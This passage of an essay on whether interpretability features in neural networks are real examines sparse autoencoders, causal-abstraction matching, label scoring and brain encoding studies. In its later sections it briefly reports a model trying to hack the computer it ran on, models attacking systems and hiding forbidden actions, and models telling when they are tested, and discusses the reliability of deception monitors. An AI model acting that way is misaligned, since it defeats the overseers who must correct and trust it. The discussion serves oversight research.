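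It does refute an extreme form of holism, on which no part of a network's activity could make a distinct contribution to what the network does. Moving "clever" to another noun left most of the sentence as it was. A more moderate holist can accept this, because a vehicle that can be changed separately may still depend on the rest of the network for its content. Suppose two networks both have a high value along (0.6, 0.8, 0) when the subject is plural. In the first, later weights use this value to produce "are". In the second, they use it only to select "they" or "it". An autoencoder trained on this layer would find the same direction in both networks, and the direction would get the same label despite its different roles.

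The neuron that contributes "John" helps to name a program in one answer and an evangelist in the other, depending on the rest of the activity. Smith takes a similar lesson from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of a word is often its use. For Smith, the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and there is no reason to expect that use to be the same everywhere. A realist can agree, since a piston is a real part of an engine even though nobody could say what it was for without knowing about the cylinder and the crankshaft.

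## Evidence from systems whose workings are already known

Nobody has a blueprint showing what each part of a brain or a trained language model does, so researchers can't check directly whether their list of its features is right. But they can test their methods on systems they already understand, or on systems that should contain nothing worth finding.

In a famous test of this kind in 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found a few voxels in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan covers thousands of voxels, so some will look active by chance unless researchers correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI has a similar problem that is harder to fix, because even a complete record of a network's computation often fits more than one explanation.

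The more often a method gives false alarms, the weaker the evidence from its positive reports. Suppose a method reports a feature in 90% of the systems that have it and 85% of the systems that lack it. A positive report then multiplies the odds that the feature is there by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If the method reported the feature in just 1% of the systems that lack it, a positive report would multiply the odds by 90. A method that misses most of the features known to be in a system also can't show that some other feature is absent.

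### Neuroscience on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors precisely enough for a simulation to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour.

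Their best-known experiment imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one. A researcher might conclude that some of those 186 were specific to Donkey Kong.

These transistors belong to circuits with simple, general functions, such as adding two numbers. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that subtracted before drawing its first frame, a transistor in the subtraction circuit would look specific to Donkey Kong, even though a spreadsheet would use it too.

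Recordings of the chip's activity were also misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel drawn had a particular brightness, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular patterns of light. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they examined had no direct connection with brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. Another method, which summarised the activity of all the transistors in six components, did better. Some components closely followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real parts of how the chip works, but finding them did little to explain how it processes information.

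Frankland and Greene compared two areas of the brain to a computer's registers, and this chip really has registers, along with adders and a clock. This is somewhat encouraging for realists, because these parts are features in the strict sense: they are working parts of the chip's procedure. A researcher whose methods missed them would be wrong to conclude that the chip had no features.

### Are brains and trained networks too different from chips?

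Jonas and Kording warn against generalising freely from chips to brains. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the chip. But many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. If a method fails on the chip, neuroscientists need some other reason to trust it on a brain.

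For the false Donkey Kong transistors, the most important difference between the chip and a neural network is probably that the chip runs separate software. Donkey Kong and Pitfall are different programs that the chip reads from memory, so there was no reason to expect any transistor to be specialised for one game. A trained network has no separate program. Whatever it has learned about the Golden Gate Bridge or verbs is in its weights, and some of its units could well be specialised. The experiment shows that apparent specialisation can be false, but it doesn't show how often this happens in networks.

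Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. People who study language models can come close to this control by comparing sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes artificial networks as a better testing ground for these tools. They are roughly similar to brains, they can learn complex tasks, and researchers can observe and change every part of them. But nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so researchers have no known answer to check a tool's results against. One way around this is to use a network that has not learned anything.

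### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Before training, a transformer's weights are random numbers and its output is gibberish. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both normal and randomised versions of the Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025, revised January 2026).

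The researchers had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe what activated each autoencoder entry. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marks showed where the entry was active. For the largest Pythia model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores on this task, but for the smallest, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower.

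A further control helps explain this. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. In an ordinary transformer, even an untrained one, "keys" starts out as the same vector every time. Random weights change this vector in a fairly consistent way, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for "keys", and the label "keys" will be correct.

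Heap and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that the input already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. In symbols, suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, most of them inactive, and D contains their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the same features are active. The other possibility is that random networks add sparse structure of their own. When the team passed vectors through a small random network, autoencoders could rebuild the outputs with sparser activity, even if the original vectors were pure noise. The team did not settle which cause matters more.

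These autoencoders found a state in the untrained network that tracks "keys", but training did not put it there and the network does nothing useful with it. A good description of what activates an entry therefore can't show that the entry is part of something the model has learned.

The trained models did differ from the randomised ones in how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured with entropy. An entry active only on "keys" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on "keys", "dogs", "spies" and "cabinets" has 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if entries there tracked more abstract properties, such as being plural. It was generally lower in the randomised models. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control with meaningless vectors also had high entropy, but an entry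 with both high entropy and an accurate description is harder to dismiss.

Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess-playing models, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. In chess, no single input symbol stands for a useful idea such as a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. "Plural subject" also depends on context, in this case the rest of the sentence, so it should be a more demanding test than "keys".

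### Planted features and random directions

Researchers can also create artificial activations from features they chose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each of four autoencoder designs exactly 3,200 entries and the correct target for how many should be active.

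When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A design can reconstruct the activations well without finding the right features because, with thousands of directions in 100 dimensions, many different combinations come close to the same vector.

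Korznikov and colleagues think that real activations would be harder still, because real features are correlated. But they may not be, because features interfere less in larger layers. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so 20 active features can easily disturb the measurement of another by √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45. In a layer of 4,000 units, the disturbance would be only about 0.07. Still, TopK succeeded in the simpler version, so the other designs failed on a problem that could be solved.

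The team also tested autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B while restricting what they could learn. In some, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In others, the directions could move, but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with where they started. A third kind kept the random weights that determine when each entry is active. The main results were:

| Test | Restricted | Ordinary |
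|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Predicting an entry's activity from its description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The most surprising result comes from the editing test, in which researchers try to change the model's output so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. They copy some of the autoencoder's entries from "Tokyo" to "Paris", using training to select which ones. With 73,728 entries to choose from, training may find a combination that works even if no single entry means "country". As with Goedecke's mind-reader, some of the knowledge comes from the procedure that searches the activity.

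A restricted autoencoder can still learn a lot. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Autoencoders with fixed directions did clearly worse, scoring 0.58 at rebuilding activations and about 0.6 at editing. So some kinds of learning do raise scores on these tests, but a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the units a model uses.

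### Rotating a layer

Even a method that never raised a false alarm might find several correct descriptions of the same network. Suppose a layer's activations are (3, 4) and a unit in the next layer has the weights (0.6, 0.8), so it computes 5. Now rotate the activations by a quarter turn, to (−4, 3), and rotate the weights in the same way, to (−0.8, 0.6). The unit still gets the same answer:

−0.8 × (−4) + 0.6 × 3 = 3.2 + 1.8 = 5

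If R is the rotation, Rᵀ undoes it, so (WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh for any activations h and any weights W applied next. The output therefore stays the same, as it does with the scrambled word vectors that Elhage and colleagues describe. This is compatible with realism about directions, since the measurement along the rotated direction is still 5.

A nonlinear step on single units rules out most rotations. Suppose the layer replaces negative values with zero. This leaves (3, 4) unchanged, and rotating it afterwards gives (−4, 3). But if we rotate first, the layer turns (−4, 3) into (0, 3), and the later weights can't recover the 4. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) studies which changes avoid this problem. If σ is the nonlinear step, a change A is allowed when some other change B satisfies

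σ(Ah) = Bσ(h)

for all h. For the rule that replaces negative values with zero, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that the only allowed changes are to reorder the units and multiply them by positive numbers. *Relative Representations* (2024) extends the point to other common nonlinear steps, which also permit at most reordering and rescaling.

The nonlinear step therefore fixes an MLP's axes, apart from their order and scale, but it doesn't give each neuron one meaning. The next layer adds the neurons' outputs together and may respond only to a combination of them.

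### How many explanations fit a tiny network?

Rotating a layer gives a new description of the same procedure, but explanations can also disagree about the procedure itself, which is a more serious problem. The no-miracles argument for features depends on how many wrong explanations could pass the same tests as the right one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took networks small enough to search thoroughly and counted the explanations that passed.

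The main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check succeeds. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ.

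Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They then listed every way to label the units in each circuit as logical steps that fit the units' activity, and found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that could carry out the steps. They tested each match by swapping values between runs, and 159 passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

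As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models in one respect. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When the team trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Removing everything outside a circuit also doesn't account for the possibility that the network uses several circuits together. But language models have far more parts that could match an explanation by accident. Méloux and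 colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

Preferring the simplest explanation would reduce the number of candidates, but in these experiments it still left more than one. It would also be odd to reject a completely different account of a network just because it involved one more unit. Joshi and colleagues suggest grouping explanations into equivalence classes, whose members we can't distinguish using the available evidence. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. A cautious realist could believe only what all the surviving explanations have in common, and then look for an experiment that rules some of them out.

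### Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

The number of explanations also depends on what counts as a match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a common way to test whether a network follows an algorithm. For an algorithm that finds out whether the subject is plural and then chooses the verb, the test works like this:

1. Use a reversible mapping to translate a layer's activations into another list of numbers, and set aside some of these for "the subject is plural".
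2. Run the network on two sentences, and copy those numbers from one run into the other.
3. Translate the altered list back into activations and let the network finish.
4. Check whether its output is what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

Training adjusts the mapping so that as many swaps as possible succeed. Researchers usually allow only rotations, so that the copied numbers are measurements along directions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. Each layer must keep enough information to identify the input and must be able to lead to every possible output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps, and the set of inputs must be countable, as it is for text.

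Roughly speaking, the theorem holds because the mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If the activations identify the sentence, an elaborate enough mapping can compute from them whether the subject is plural, whether the first noun is plural or how many letters the sentence has. After a swap, it can convert the result into whatever activations make the network give the required answer. The network could then match an algorithm that counts letters as a step in choosing the right verb.

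The experiments show that this is partly a practical problem too. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores with complicated mappings on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

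But the theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone can find it. In another task, one of the algorithms never scored much above 50%, which is chance level, with any mapping the team tried. The complicated mappings also failed when the language models had to handle names that were not in the mappings' training data.

Philosophers raised a similar problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a naive definition of computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them would correspond to the steps of a word processor. The usual reply was that a computer must also respond correctly when its states are changed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that the new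 theorem is stronger than these arguments, because the matched networks do respond correctly to such changes.

### Does restricting the mapping beg the question?

Allowing only rotations or other linear mappings blocks the theorem. But an instrumentalist could object that this restriction assumes what realists need to prove. If researchers consider only directions, any features they find will be directions. The restriction then seems to reflect the researchers' preferences rather than the network.

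The restriction is justified even for someone who doesn't believe in features, because, as with linear probes, it limits the search to information that the next layer can use directly. Networks can also fail the restricted test, as the untrained language models did, so a success gives us information about the network, even though it can't show that all its features are directions. But the restriction may exclude real features, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to expect linear features, but admit that they have no general rule for how complicated a mapping may be.

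Linear mappings can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model in which one direction records whether the subject is a man or a woman, and another determines whether the verb is singular or plural. With invented numbers, "The man next to the counter" might have activations (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" (3, −1). Only the second number affects the verb, so the model outputs "is" for both.

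A researcher who combines the two into the direction (0.71, 0.71) gets a measurement of −2.84 for the man and 1.42 for the woman. Copying the woman's measurement into the man's sentence adds 4.26 times the direction and changes the activations to about (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model outputs "are". The edit wrongly suggests that the model chooses a plural verb because the subject is a woman. Checking for silent units, which Makelov and colleagues warned about, would not expose the mistake, because both directions here vary in normal use. The team found false features of this kind in trained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

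A better safeguard is to test a match on new cases. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a child who has learned to judge whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two answers agree. If the child has really learned this procedure, it should also work when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. Similarly, a mapping for a network that works for Juana and Kristi should also work for other names.

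This requirement doesn't beg the question against instrumentalists, because prediction is their own standard. They may say it concedes their view, since we would be choosing between mappings by how useful they are. But finding a mapping useful doesn't make it work on new names, so if one mapping works on them and another doesn't, the difference must have something to do with the network.

Dennett's account of patterns suggests a similar answer. If a description's length includes the mapping, a mapping that contains the whole algorithm lengthens the description without explaining anything about the network. A single direction adds much less length. Intermediate cases, where a somewhat more complicated mapping fits somewhat better, remain hard to judge.

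We also need some preference for simplicity to say that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network treats the subject as plural in every sentence with a plural subject, and also in one strange sentence with a singular subject. We could say that its state represents "plural subject" and misrepresents the strange sentence. We could also say that it represents "plural subject or this strange sentence", which fits perfectly and makes the network's answer correct by definition. Harding's third condition, that a representation must be able to misrepresent, therefore gives realists a reason to accept a simpler description that fits slightly less well.

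## How well feature descriptions predict and control behaviour

Realists treat a feature description's success at predicting and controlling behaviour as evidence about what a network contains, while instrumentalists require only that success, so they need to demonstrate it. Dennett objected to astrology on the grounds that astrologers have never made a fortune by betting on their predictions. Researchers can now test thousands of feature labels in a similar way, by checking predictions based on them, and the results are mixed.

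A label such as "plural subject" might help someone predict when a state will be active, predict what the model will do, or change what it does. It can be good for one of these and bad for another. Astral Codex Ten describes Anthropic's investigation of cases where its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack the computer it was running on. Some of the active autoencoder entries represented security risks and unsafe code. When the researchers blocked these entries, the model became more aggressive, contrary to what the labels would suggest. The same states had apparently been helping to hold it back.

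### How to score a label

Researchers usually score a state's label much as Heap and colleagues did, by giving it to a language model, asking the model to predict the state's activity on new texts, and comparing the predictions with the real activity. OpenAI's 2023 project on the neurons of GPT-2 XL compared them by correlation. For example, if the label is "plural noun" and the text is "The keys opened doors", the language model might predict activations of 0, 10, 0 and 10 for the four words, while the real activations are 0, 9, 0 and 3. The correlation is 0.82, which is a good score. But the label omits that the state is three times as active on the subject as on the object, which may be the most important fact about it.

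Other tests measure only how well a description predicts whether a feature will be active, using a mix of texts that activate it and random texts that don't. A description can score well on these tests even if the feature misses most of the texts that fit it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sentences have plural subjects, and a feature is active on 60 of those 200 and on nothing else. A researcher tests the label "plural subject" on 50 sentences that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. The label is right about all the active ones. Of the 940 inactive sentences, 140 have plural subjects, so the label will be wrong about roughly 7 of the 50 inactive sentences in the test. It scores 93%, although the feature misses 70% of plural subjects. If the property were rarer, the random sentences would hardly ever include one that the feature had missed, and the score would be close to 100%.

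### Does a feature respond to everything that fits?

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests whether an autoencoder's entries activate on new texts similar to those that already activate them. The autoencoder has about a million entries and was trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each entry, the researchers collected 15 short texts that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write 10 more of the same kind. The entry's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini saw only the example texts, not a label for the entry, so a badly worded label could not lower the result.

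Most entries did well. But among the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Chance would explain only about two of the 82, because an entry with a true response rate of 90% would respond to five or fewer out of ten suitable texts about once in 600 tests. The correlation between label scores and sensitivity was only 0.24.

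To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, the researchers asked people to compare texts with an entry's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The judges called 79% of the texts that had failed to activate an entry indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The entries therefore failed to respond to texts that looked to people just like the ones they responded to.

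Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. "Many" seems a little strong for 82 out of 1,347 (6%), but the 1,347 were favourable cases, because the researchers had already dropped 79% of the entries they sampled. Some were too rare to test, and others stopped activating when the researchers shortened their texts. Sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 entries to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One likely reason is feature splitting, as with the separate entry for "keys".

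How much a gap matters depends on what the entry is used for. An entry that is active only on harmful requests, but misses a third of them, would still help a researcher find examples to study. It would be a bad filter, because it would let a third of harmful requests through.

### Descriptions that rebuild the activity

Labels describe one entry at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a whole activation vector in a few paragraphs of English, and test the description by trying to rebuild the vector from it. One copy of the model receives the vector and writes the description. A second copy receives only the description and produces a vector. Training rewards them for a close match, which the researchers, who work at Anthropic, measure as

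score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

Always answering with the mean vector would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. However, the researchers had first taught both copies to work with ordinary summaries of the text, and this alone typically scored 0.3 to 0.4. A description of what the model has read, with nothing about what it is doing with it, can therefore achieve about half the final score.

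Some of the descriptions also contain false claims. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king who isn't in the text. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read for themes and check important findings by other methods.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before the model wrote any Russian, the descriptions kept mentioning a user whose first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. The case is better evidence that the descriptions are useful than another good rebuilding score, because nobody had trained or scored them on finding errors in training data.

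Control was less reliable. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude normally finished the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, turned both descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

### Comparisons with simpler methods

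A feature description that predicts well is still unnecessary if something simpler predicts just as well. In 2025, several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, and the simpler methods mostly did better.

Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes trained on autoencoder entries with ordinary probes trained on the raw activations. If the entries were the model's own variables, they should help most when labelled examples are scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, or when the test texts differ from the training texts. The team tested all four situations. The probes trained on entries did better on some datasets, but a researcher who could choose between both kinds of probe did no better overall than one who had only the ordinary kind. The entries could also be used to find errors in the datasets, but so could simple methods.

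In March 2025, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind reported similar results for detecting harmful requests. Linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes built on autoencoder entries, including on kinds of request that were not in the training data. Training the autoencoders on conversations narrowed the gap without closing it. The team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority. One reason for the gap is that an autoencoder discards whatever it fails to rebuild from the activations, while a probe on the raw activations can use all the information in them.

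AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, also tested control. The aim was to make a model bring a given concept into its answers while still doing what the user asked. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and combined the three grades as

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

with a score of 0 if any grade is 0. Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. A model that only talked about the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the question, would get nothing. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training, and autoencoder directions were not competitive. For detecting concepts, one of the best methods was a difference between average vectors, like the one Lepori and colleagues used.

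These results are awkward for instrumentalists who want to defend feature talk in particular. Someone who prompts a model describes it differently, as if it were a system that understands requests and carries them out. If usefulness justifies a description, the one used in prompting is often better justified than the one in terms of features. But a prompt telling a model that it isn't being evaluated may only make evaluation more prominent, whereas an internal edit can weaken the relevant state directly. Such edits don't always require elaborate methods. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that when Anthropic studied whether Claude Sonnet could tell it was being tested, simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

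Later work found that autoencoders can steer models better than AxBench had suggested. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov showed that AxBench's approach had mixed two kinds of entry. Some entries have a label that describes the texts that activate them, but pushing on them affects the output in ways that have little to do with that label. Others push the output towards what their label describes. When the researchers chose entries by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods that learn from labelled examples. The neuron that contributes "John" had a similar problem, because its label was based on the texts that activate it and left John out.

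Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that the negative results concern concepts researchers already have in mind, whereas autoencoders are better suited to finding ones nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's researchers seem to find this use worthwhile, since their June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls autoencoders a valuable tool and reports work on a new version. None of this shows that an autoencoder's entries are the model's own units, since the entries could help researchers find concepts either way.

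### Instrumentalism in practice?

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a shift towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, though the team doesn't yet think the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress.

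Most of the reasons Lindsey gives for postponing the question concern urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide things they were not allowed to do, and somebody has to find out why. A team can postpone a question for such reasons and still believe that it has an answer, so the postponement need not be a concession to instrumentalism.

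The two jobs also need different things from a description. A monitor only needs to raise alarms at the right times, even if "deception" is not the true content of the state it reads. That is still a demanding standard. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones, and 1 action in 10,000 is bad. Only about 1 alarm in 112 is correct, and the monitor misses a tenth of the bad actions.

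An investigation into why a model did something needs more than accurate predictions. An explanation based on a belief that the situation was a test might predict the same behaviour in every case so far as one based on a habit of pursuing high scores. The two could still call for different repairs, so investigators need to know which is right, at least about the causes they can change. Anthropic's change of plan is therefore better described as a choice of priorities than as a view about what features are. But it weakens one argument for realism, which relied on the hope that researchers would soon have a complete list of a large model's features and could show that the list worked.

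### Predicting a brain from a language model

Brain researchers also compare feature descriptions with a rival. The descriptions are traditional, labelled linguistic features, such as speech sounds, parts of speech and grammatical relations, and the rival is a language model's unlabelled activations.

To compare them, researchers build an encoding model, which works in the opposite direction from decoding. For each electrode, and for each delay before or after a word begins, they fit

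predicted brain activity = w · h + b

where h is the language model's vector for the word, and then test the prediction on parts of the recording that they kept out of the fitting. They can put a list of traditional features in place of h and see which does better.

Ariel Goldstein and colleagues compared language models with recordings from electrodes on the brains of people listening to a 30-minute podcast. BFHU's *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI* reports their main finding, that the timing of the brain's language processing corresponds to the order of a language model's layers. Early layers of models such as GPT-2 XL best predicted activity soon after a word, and deeper layers best predicted later activity, especially in Broca's area, a region important for language. Traditional units such as phonemes (speech sounds) and morphemes (the meaningful parts of words)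 did not capture the activity as well.

In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (2024), Kumar, Sumers and colleagues made a similar comparison using fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. BERT's vectors predicted brain activity better than parts of speech and grammatical relations did in most of the language areas they examined, and so did the additions that attention makes to those vectors.

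BERT had an advantage in this comparison because its vectors also encode word meanings, which labels such as "noun" and "object" leave out. Its vectors are also much longer, with 768 numbers for each of 12 layers, or 9,216 in all. In a fairer comparison, the researchers used the 144 parts of BERT's attention, called heads, and recorded only the size of each head's addition, not its content. In areas at the side of the temporal lobe, these 144 numbers still did better than the traditional features and better than vectors for the meanings of single words. They had no such advantage in higher-level language areas.

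Some of the heads have recognisable functions. When BERT processes "hatch the secret plan", one head brings information from "hatch" to "plan", which seems to mark the plan as the thing being hatched. In some language areas of the brain, heads that carried more information about particular grammatical relations also predicted activity better. So the unlabelled description may predict brain activity partly because it carries information about grammatical relations that linguists label.

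### Does a good fit identify a mechanism?

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, use research of this kind to make the strong claim that language models are plausible models of the computations behind human language. Their reason is that language models and brains both store all the structures of language together, in patterns across many units, and learn them from use. On this view, rules and categories are summaries that theorists make afterwards. For example, English speakers say "he drove her crazy" but not "he drove her sad". A linguist might look for a rule behind this, but a language model learns which combinations occur. Nastase and colleagues add that no formal test identifies subjects in every language. In English the person who likes something is the subject ("I like it"), but in Spanish that person is an indirect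 object ("me encanta").

If they are right, "plural subject" is a convenient label for a region of a much more varied pattern. That would fit Dennett's view and the finding that being a subject is a matter of degree in multilingual BERT. The pattern could still have structure. The formula McCoy and colleagues used to move "clever" from the poet to the spy combines words with roles by a general rule, even though the vectors it describes are spread over thousands of units.

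Elliot Murphy, who studies language in the brain, replies that such alignment does not identify a mechanism. A model and a brain could produce matching activity by different procedures, and several findings show how easily this could happen.

Goldstein and colleagues reported that a language model's vector for the next word predicts brain activity before a listener hears that word, which suggests that the brain is predicting it. *Language Models*, a commentary in the journal eLife, explains how Schönmann and colleagues later tested this with a passive control system that represents only the current word. Because "happy" often comes before "birthday", the vector for "birthday" can be partly predicted from "happy" alone. The same apparent sign of prediction appeared in the control system, even though that system predicts nothing. The effect comes from the language itself, so it would appear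 whether or not the brain predicts the next word.

The match between layers and timing may have an equally simple explanation. Deeper layers usually contain more information from earlier words, and the brain probably also takes time to combine a word with its context. Any two systems that add context gradually could line up in this way, even if one built trees and the other followed an automaton. Language models also match brain responses to some extent before any training. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) investigated why, and found that during training the match follows a model's grasp of linguistic rules more closely than its ability to reason or use world knowledge. That makes the match more interesting for the study of grammar, but a model could learn to follow the rules in many ways.

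An intervention would be stronger evidence, as it was for probes. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) compared language models that had been made worse at predicting brain activity with well-matched models that had kept this ability. The altered models did substantially worse on language tests, so the information that helps predict brain activity seems to overlap with the information a model needs to handle language. But a brain and a model could need the same information and still compute with it differently, just as the subject machine and the network that adds up votes both need to know which nouns are plural but use that information in different ways.

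A test on sentences for which the rival accounts make different predictions would help most. An ordinary podcast contains few pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", so a model can predict a listener's responses to it well even if it handles roles quite differently from the listener. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki's study has weaknesses, but it did test sentences like these, and transformers did worse than a model with a separate vector for each role.

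### New conditions, rivals and cost

A feature description's predictive success should count only if it extends to conditions that matter and that differ from those that produced the description. Goodfire's researchers report that labels for neurons predict when the neurons will be active. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that people first studied the inside of models in large part to anticipate trouble in unexpected situations, and so asks which prompts a claim like Goodfire's covers. A label that predicts a neuron's activity on a random web page may fail on the rare request that leads a model to do harm. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list predicting behaviour in new situations among the field's unsolved problems.

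The description also has to do better than the best simple alternative, which depends on the claim. A label might be compared with a list of words that activate the entry. A probe on autoencoder entries should be compared with a probe on the raw activations, and steering with a sentence in the prompt. Beating chance is not enough, since the nouns-only LSTM did that easily.

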